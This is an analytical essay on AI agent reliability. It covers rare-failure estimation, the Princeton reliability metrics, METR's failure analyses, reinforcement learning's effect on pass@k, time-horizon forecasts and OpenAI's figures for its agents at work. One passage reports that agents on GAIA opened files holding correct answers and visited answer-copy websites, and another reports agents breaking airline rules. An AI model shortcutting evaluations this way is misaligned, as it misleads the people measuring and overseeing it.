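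For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to train the copy. The researchers could work out the true probabilities because these events depended on whether particular words or word fragments appeared in the output. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples from the copy gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of attempts. The main danger is that the copy may learn only some of the ways an event can happen, which usually makes the estimate too low.

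Other methods work in stages. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on a technique that breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. For example, a probability of one in 100,000 is the product of five steps with a 10% chance each. Estimating it this way takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically reallocates samples to the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in the rare event. It uses the model's internal activity to identify these outputs, so it doesn't require training a second model.

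Some methods never find the event, so they return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a scoring rule that can still compare methods when this happens and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

None of this work has yet measured a 99.9% success rate for a working agent. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking their estimates on larger ones would have taken too much computing. They also kept the input fixed, so they measured how often a model fails by chance on one task, not how likely an agent is to meet a task it always fails. Finally, someone has to define the failure beforehand in a form that a program can check, which is possible for deleting a database but not for a kind of mistake nobody has thought of.

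## Does reliability improve more slowly than peak ability?

Nobody has tracked a 99% horizon over time, so evidence on whether agents are becoming dependable has to come from other measures. If reliability improves more slowly than peak ability, a rising 50% horizon will increasingly overstate the work people can hand over to an agent. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models had become less reliable as they grew larger and easier to instruct. Those models are long out of date, but a Princeton University group reached a similar conclusion about agents in 2026. Experiments with reinforcement learning and METR's analysis of failed runs seem to support the opposite conclusion.

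### What the Princeton study measured

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three co-authors released a first version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in February 2026, covering 14 models from 18 months of releases. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over 24 months. The team took its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. It has four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

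| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | 3 | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and is higher on the tasks it gets right |
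| Safety | 2 | How often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations could do |

The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, many of which require browsing the web or reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, so any remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

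They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with tool faults injected at a 20% rate, and with changed date formats and field names. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because one catastrophic violation can outweigh many harmless runs.

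### What changed over 24 months

Accuracy, the average success rate on a single attempt, rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely rose on GAIA. The newest models in the final version, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. But Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that those two were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

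Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved clearly. The tracker's calibration scores range from 0.36 for the least accurate agent to 0.93 for the most reliable one. Agents also got better at following rules. The least accurate agent broke no rules on 67% of tasks, while the best agent broke none on 99%.

Newer agents were better at identifying their failed tasks on τ-bench but mostly worse at it on GAIA. An agent may therefore correctly estimate that it gets about 80% of tasks right without being able to identify the 20% it gets wrong. Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well, which left little room for improvement, but rewording the instructions reduced some agents' accuracy much more than others'.

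Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, and sometimes more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy.

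### How accuracy affects the consistency score

The most important of the four consistency metrics is outcome consistency, which shows whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency for one task = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task can get only three scores:

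| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails scores as high on consistency as one that always succeeds, so the score tends to be lowest for agents with middling success rates. If an agent has the same chance of success, q, on every run of every task, its expected score over five runs is 1 − 3.2q(1−q). That is 0.71 when q is 10% or 90%, but 0.20 when q is 50%. An agent that improved from 10% to 50% would therefore look much less consistent.

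The tracker's scores show the same dip. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one with 50.3% has 0.55, and one with 79.0% has 0.87. This weakens the finding about small models, because a model with low accuracy can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time.

The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, gives a fairer comparison. With five runs per task and average accuracy a,

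outcome consistency ≈ 1 − 3.2 × a(1−a) × (1 − intraclass correlation)

Solving this for each agent on the tracker gives an average correlation of about 0.7 for the four agents with accuracies of 75% to 80%, and a little under 0.6 for the other eleven. The most accurate agents therefore seem more consistent even after allowing for their accuracy. The calculation is rough, because the tracker combines two very different benchmarks into one score for each agent. But Mustahsan and colleagues also found higher correlations for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o on GAIA, so consistency has probably improved somewhat more than the headline trend suggests.

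### How well the conclusion holds up

The February version calculated this metric incorrectly. It gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted as no consistency. After four readers reported the mistake, Princeton University corrected the formula and found that the general trend still held.

The correction also made the metric more dependent on accuracy. The researchers wanted to separate reliability from accuracy, so that a more accurate agent would not automatically look more reliable. They tried to do this in the original formula by comparing an agent's variation with the most that was possible at its success rate. The new formula uses the same maximum for every success rate.

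The predictability part of the overall score depends on accuracy too. It uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Predictability also varies most between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99.

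So the correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability across the tracker's 15 agents is unsurprising. More accurate agents are nearly always more reliable by this measure, and the dispute is about how much more.

The answer depends partly on the scale. Between the least and the most reliable agent, reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks small beside the rise in accuracy from 17% to 75%. But the gap between reliability and a perfect score of 1 shrinks by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate falls by 70%, from 83% to 25%, so the two improvements look much more alike on that scale. Neither comparison is clearly right, because the reliability score averages different quantities and is not a probability.

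In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if their trend continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data cannot yet test this prediction.

The benchmarks are also small. With 26 airline tasks, one task going from five successes to three lowers outcome consistency by nearly 0.04. The researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark. Since the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves, it could also change how consistent the model looks. The researchers plan to test agents in commercial coding software such as Claude Code and Codex.

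On GAIA, agents could also open a file that contained the correct answer, and some went to websites with copies of the answers. The team has since blocked these routes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

In the study's favour, the researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed slow progress. Models from all three companies also gave similar results. The study provides good evidence that agents remained inconsistent while their accuracy rose, but much weaker evidence about how fast their reliability improved.

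### Would enough ability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully say that it is certain. One could therefore argue that agents will become reliable simply by becoming more capable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for perfect agents in an appendix, and compares it to the point that a classifier which makes no errors can't be unfair to any group, which is true but is of little use for understanding real classifiers.

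They reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay that way, because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, and a company can plan only around failures that recur on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differed in this way on Li and colleagues' business tasks. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show how an agent will respond when a user rewords the same request.

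The objection partly holds well before agents reach perfect accuracy, though, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. For a given accuracy, an agent is least consistent when it fails at random with equal probability on every task. Even then, its expected outcome consistency over five runs is 0.85 at 95% accuracy and 0.97 at 99%. So greater ability does eventually bring consistency on a fixed set of tasks. But people tend to give better agents harder work, which can keep success rates in the middle range where consistency is low.

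High accuracy also doesn't make the remaining failures harmless or easy to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues think that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. This is their judgement rather than a result of the study.

### Fewer repeated mistakes

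METR gave reliability a much larger role in recent progress. In its 2025 paper, it attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and use of tools. Contractors had read through the agents' runs on five groups of tasks where newer models did much better than older ones. METR then took 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, and gave each failure one main cause:

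| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 would often run a command that caused an error and then run it again instead of trying something else. Such failures fell from 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But half of o1's failures came from giving up early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's.

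The two columns are hard to compare directly because o1 could do more of the tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. METR also ran o1 in slightly different software because the model had seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, and some of the improvement in handling errors may have come from that change. The counts cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often each agent recovered from a mistake and went on to succeed.

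METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, which also gives no sign that reliability is falling behind. This is weak evidence, though, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. In the most studied form, the model attempts maths or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on maths, code and problems that include images.

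The trained models did better than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while peak ability, measured by success within 256 attempts (pass@256), steadily fell.

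Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 because it affects problems differently. Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

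With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. Making the trained models' answers more random did not close the gap with the base model. However, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its peak ability.

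Later work disagrees about whether reinforcement learning can do the same. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that current methods mainly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve, on mathematical and other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes the opposite finding, that a model can discover solutions its base model lacked entirely if it is trained enough on unfamiliar tasks. Losing peak ability is still a practical problem for developers, and *AGPO* (2026) proposes a training method meant to prevent it.

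*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss comes from how developers usually train models. A model typically makes eight attempts at each problem per round. If one succeeds, the model's estimated chance of success is 1 in 8, and at that rate it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems it could solve before.

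Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The fall in peak ability therefore does not seem inherent to reinforcement learning.

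Agents may differ from models that answer in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The model had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. The base model solved 77 of 100 of these questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. The two models did about equally well with only one or a few attempts, so in this case training raised peak ability but not single-attempt success.

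The difference could be due to chance, as the trained model solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. The base model may also have been able to solve some of those five, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a question fails 64 times in a row about half the time. The same training left the number of maths problems solved unchanged at 84, but this is weak evidence about the earlier maths results because Zhai and colleagues had not trained the model on mathematics.

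A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus that falls between these positions. Reinforcement learning makes a base model succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves, and it may also produce new abilities near the limit of what the model can do. The experiments by Yue, Chen, Zhai and their colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

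### Different meanings of reliability

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compares. The Princeton researchers compare reliability with accuracy, which is average success on one attempt. Yue and colleagues compare accuracy with success over many attempts. Accuracy can grow faster than both consistency and peak ability, so both findings can be true. The Princeton study therefore does not show that reliability improves more slowly than peak ability measured by pass@k. The Princeton researchers do report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, but a large gap at one time does not show that the gap is growing.

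The same change can look large or small depending on how reliability is measured. In the example with 100 problems, training raised the chance of five successes in a row from 0.001% to about 35%, an enormous gain for someone who needs repeated success. The Princeton metric, outcome consistency, would rise only from 0.71 to 0.83 over five runs, because the base model failed most of the time and so already scored well for consistency.

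METR uses "reliability" to mean making fewer mistakes during a run and recovering from more of them. Reliability in this sense helps agents complete long tasks, so it raises the 50% horizon itself. Suppose an agent halves its error rate per step and can then complete tasks twice as long half the time. If evaluators then test it on those longer tasks, it still succeeds on only half of its attempts and looks no more consistent than before.

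Reliability engineers use a broader definition. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system will perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it under stated conditions. Under this definition, greater accuracy and stopping to ask for help when the agent can't support an answer both count towards reliability. A correct answer reached by invalid reasoning counts as a failure. An agent could therefore become much more reliable without completing any more tasks.

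An agent can be scored at a given success threshold by counting the tasks on which its chance of success is above that threshold. In the same example, the base model meets an 80% threshold on none of the 100 problems, and the trained model meets it on 60. At a 5% threshold, the base model meets it on all 100 and the trained model on 60. This kind of training therefore looks like rapid progress at a high threshold and like a decline at a very low one.

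## How much does the threshold move forecasts, and what do data from real work show?

To forecast with time horizons, a forecaster picks a milestone, such as tasks that take a person a month, and a success threshold. The forecaster then extends the trend until the horizon at that threshold reaches the milestone. If growth is exponential,

time to milestone = doubling time × log2(milestone length / current horizon)

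Using its usual fit, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. To reach one working month, or 167 hours, the 50% horizon has to double 3.8 times and the 80% horizon 7.2 times.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
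| 3.6 months | March 2027 | March 2028 | 12 months |
| 7 months | April 2028 | April 2030 | 24 months |

Within each row, only the threshold changes. The dates differ more than they would for most models because Opus 4.6 has an unusually wide gap between its two horizons. With the shared-slope estimates of 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, the dates at the faster doubling time become May 2027 and February 2028, only 9 months apart.

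The milestone's length matters about as much as the threshold. A working year is 12 times as long as a working month, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 10 times as long as its 80% horizon. Models would therefore reach one-year tasks at 50% reliability at almost the same time as one-month tasks at 80%. A forecast that omits the success rate is about as vague as one that doesn't specify whether the task takes a month or a year.

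The threshold matters less if progress is speeding up. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI then reaches 80% reliability on one-month tasks only 7 months after it reaches 50%, and on one-year tasks only 5 months after.

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, uses an 80% threshold and a trend that speeds up over time. It projects that by 2027, AI systems will be able to do software tasks that take people years. An 80% threshold fits the scenario better than 50% would, because its main milestone is an AI that can take over the work of top programmers. But with growth that fast, a 50% threshold would have brought the milestone forward by months rather than years.

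### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

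By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the earlier median forecast much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in ten months would reach that median. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives a similar figure, taking the horizon from 12 hours in February to about 96 hours by the end of December.

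The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon could therefore move a forecast as much as switching to the 80% threshold.

A forecast of the 80% horizon would also have gone out of date, but the new result would have looked less dramatic. Cotra's median implied that the 50% horizon would grow about 4.5-fold in 2026. The same growth would have raised the 80% horizon from 42 minutes, METR staff's figure for Opus 4.5, to about 3.2 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached half the year-end forecast at 50%, but a little over a third at 80%. The 80% estimates for both models are noisy, so the difference may not be real.

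Results on individual tasks show the effect of the threshold without a fitted curve. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (about three quarters) at least once, but only four (about a fifth) reliably.

Cotra also questions whether horizons will still make sense for tasks of many weeks. Several people can rarely split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide month-long projects and almost always divide year-long ones. If all long projects were collections of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

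This argument depends on a high threshold because of the word "consistently". A year-long project contains about 25 tasks of 80 hours each. If any failure ruins the project and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 80% of such tasks completes the project 0.4% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 99% completes it 78% of the time. Agents that manage the work could make a lower success rate workable by catching failures and ordering repairs, but only if they can tell which parts have failed. A 50% horizon of 80 hours would therefore not be enough to conclude that project length no longer matters.

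### What OpenAI's agents do at work

Benchmarks can't show whether a forecast's milestone has arrived in actual workplaces. The most detailed public figures on that come from OpenAI, which estimated how often its coding agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. It published them in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

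| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied even more by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Agents were therefore one percentage point short of an 80% threshold on monitoring and 55 points short on writing this code.

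An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how OpenAI judged success. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. OpenAI later updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so the two reports' figures may not match.

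Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can skew the measured success rate considerably. If a fifth of tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% (if all the unclear cases are failures) to 57% (if they are all successes).

The September report also found that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months. Counting these successes would therefore more than double an agent's success rate on such tasks, compared with counting only unaided ones. Allowing help can change the result as much as changing the threshold does.

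OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't correct for this, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. If agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% lifts the average from 30% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August, measured by the amount of text the agents produced.

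The rise from 23% to 46% could also understate how much agents improved, because researchers increasingly gave them higher-level work, which may have been harder than older tasks of the same length. The rise is good evidence that agents finished a larger share of the work they received, but weaker evidence of how much they improved.

OpenAI staff value the agents despite their low success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Staff also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

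### The gap between benchmarks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. To get a benchmark estimate for each company's models, Naam converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, Naam finds these gaps:

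| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work horizon | Multiple of Google's real-work horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate, 26.7 hours, implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

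If Naam used the same 12 minutes in every comparison with OpenAI, AI 2027's figure was about 22 hours, slightly below the benchmark estimate for the best models. AI 2027 would then have been roughly right about benchmarks. If Naam is right, AI 2027's error was to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of real work.

### Whether the gap shrinks at 50%

OpenAI's two length groups allow an estimate of the 50% horizon for real work. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the groups are about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. A logistic curve through October's success rates at those lengths has a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 16 minutes, reasonably close to the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply.

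On benchmarks, the 80% horizon comes to 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours. If the 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long, as it was for GPT-5, it is about 36 hours. That fits the working-week tasks reported for GPT-6 Astra in November.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models | about 36 hours | 6.6 hours | 5.5 |
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks | about 2.2 hours | 12 minutes | 11 |
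| Gap | about 16-fold | 33-fold | |

At a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks by about half, from 33-fold to 16-fold. The high threshold therefore accounts for about one of the gap's five doublings, and differences between the benchmark and the work account for the other four. If the benchmark curve were as flat as Opus 4.6's, with a ratio of 10, the gap would still be about 30-fold at 50%, and the threshold would explain almost none of it.

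METR's usual 50% figure and the 80% horizon for real work differ by a factor of about 180, and much of that gap comes from the different thresholds.

### Three objections

One of Naam's three objections to the argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. Converting its scores into time horizons adds uncertainty, especially since METR's older suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the conversion would have to overstate the horizon 33-fold to remove the gap at 80%, an error equal to about 18 months of progress at the recent rate. The reported working-week horizon also makes that unlikely.

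Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would not show what the best models can do. Such a lead could explain why the gap is larger for the best models (133-fold) than for OpenAI's own (33-fold), but not the 33-fold gap itself, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's work.

Anthropic has published less data that could settle the question. According to The Rundown AI, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This share of supervised work can't be converted into an 80% horizon. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, but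 Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix, or to make a wrong idea work. Such tasks cap the success rate, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible at every length. A curve that matches the measured horizons would then put the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks at about 48 minutes instead of 12, and the 50% horizon at about 3.2 hours instead of 2.2. The gap would shrink to about 8-fold at 80% and 11-fold at 50%.

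Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the gap is wider at 80%, but they can't plausibly explain the whole gap. An agent with a 50% horizon of 36 hours and a slope like GPT-5's should succeed on about 89% of the tasks in OpenAI's shorter group and 82% of those in the longer group. For those rates to fall to 46% and 35%, about 48% of the shorter tasks and 57% of the longer ones would have to be impossible.

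OpenAI's data on interventions suggest that the true share of impossible tasks is lower, because tasks that agents finished with help were clearly possible. If more than half of the successes on longer tasks still involved help in October, the total success rate was above 70%, so less than 30% of the tasks could have been impossible. The figure of more than half comes from earlier months and a different method, and it had probably fallen by October. But even if only a third of successes involved help, at most 48% of the longer tasks could have been impossible.

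### Messier work or a different clock

Much of the gap may come from how people measure human time. OpenAI's researchers usually know their own code and experiments, so their estimates of how long "a person" would take may describe someone much faster than the newcomers METR times. The 16-fold gap at the 50% threshold falls within the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe experienced insiders, its agents might be doing about as well as the benchmark predicts, and the gap would reflect how much faster insiders finish the same tasks.

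Messiness could also explain the gap. METR estimated in 2025 that each messy feature lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, so five or six extra features would account for the difference between the predicted 89% and the actual 46%. Research work could well have that many more messy features than METR's test tasks, but the estimate comes from much older models and may not hold for current ones.

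Either explanation alone could account for most of the gap at 50%. We can't tell them apart from OpenAI's figures, but they lead to different forecasts. If the gap comes mainly from the human times, real-work horizons are shorter by a roughly constant factor and should grow as fast as benchmark horizons. If it comes mainly from messiness, real-work horizons could grow more slowly, because training and testing both favour tasks that a program can score. Naam similarly argues that benchmarks tend to leave out messy work because a machine has to judge the result.

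### Whether the gap is widening

According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Fitting a curve to OpenAI's March figures as well as its October ones shows how much this conclusion depends on the threshold:

| Success threshold | March horizon | October horizon | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
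| 23% | 2.8 hours | about 14 hours | 4.9-fold | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Kinniment and colleagues found that agents' time horizons on benchmarks doubled every 3.6 months. On real work, time horizons grew about as fast at a 23% reliability threshold, slightly more slowly at 50% and much more slowly at 80%. The results differed by threshold because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve from a slope of 1.0 to 0.66.

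The rapid growth at low success rates does not depend much on the curve. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than on tasks half as long in March. The horizon at a 23% threshold must therefore have at least doubled in seven months, unless the change in delegated tasks explains the improvement.

The 80% row is much less certain, because all four success rates are below 50% and the curve has to extend to tasks far shorter than two hours. If agents had succeeded on 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, and on 33% in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have grown fourfold, from about 6 minutes to 24, which would match the benchmark trend. Differences of two percentage points could easily come from the classifier or the choice of tasks.

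Success rates on tasks of a few minutes to an hour would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon. The mix of work would also need to stay the same each month, since a shift toward monitoring could make agents look more reliable, and a shift toward serving code less reliable.

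## What success rate does deployment require?

OpenAI's researchers value agents that finish fewer than half of their longer tasks unaided, but no airline would accept an autopilot with that record. The success rate an AI needs to be worth using depends on how much a success is worth, how much harm a failure does and whether anyone catches the failure in time. Users who can estimate these factors can calculate the success rate they need instead of assuming 50% or 80%.

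### When nobody checks the work

Suppose a successful task is worth V dollars and a failure that nobody notices costs L. Each attempt by the AI costs a. The alternative is to have a person do the task, which yields H after wages. If the AI succeeds with probability p, it yields pV − (1−p)L − a on average. It is worth using when this is at least H, which means

p ≥ (H + a + L) / (V + L)

With V = 100, H = 40 and a = 5, the formula gives these thresholds:

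| Cost of an undetected failure | Success threshold | Acceptable failures |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 45% | 55 in 100 |
| $100 | 72.5% | about 28 in 100 |
| $1,000 | 95% | 5 in 100 |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | about 5 in 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 99.95% | about 5 in 10,000 |

The highest acceptable failure rate is (V − H − a)/(V + L). The numerator, $55 here, is how much more an AI that never failed would yield than the person does. When L is much larger than V, making failures ten times as costly cuts the acceptable failure rate about tenfold.

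In this example, a 50% threshold is right only if an undetected failure costs $10, and an 80% threshold only if it costs $175. The 98% minimum that METR gives for some hard-to-check tasks would correspond to a failure cost of $2,650.

People also make mistakes that nobody notices, so H falls as L rises. If a person succeeds with probability q and costs w, the AI is the better choice when

p ≥ q − (w − a)/(V + L)

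If a person costs $59 and succeeds 99% of the time, the AI's threshold is still 45% when failure costs nothing, but it rises to 94% at L = 1,000 and 98.5% at L = 10,000. It never exceeds 99%, because an AI that is cheaper and equally reliable is always the better choice. When failures are very costly, the saving on wages hardly matters, so the AI has to be about as reliable as the person.

This assumes somebody has to do the task. At L = 10,000, the person would lose $60 per task on average, so a user who could skip the task would. The AI would then need a success rate of 99.1% to be worth using at all.

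### When somebody checks the work

Now suppose that a check costing v catches every failure, and that a person then does the task at cost h. Using the AI costs a + v every time, plus h whenever it fails. The person alone costs h every time. The AI is therefore cheaper when

p > (a + v) / h

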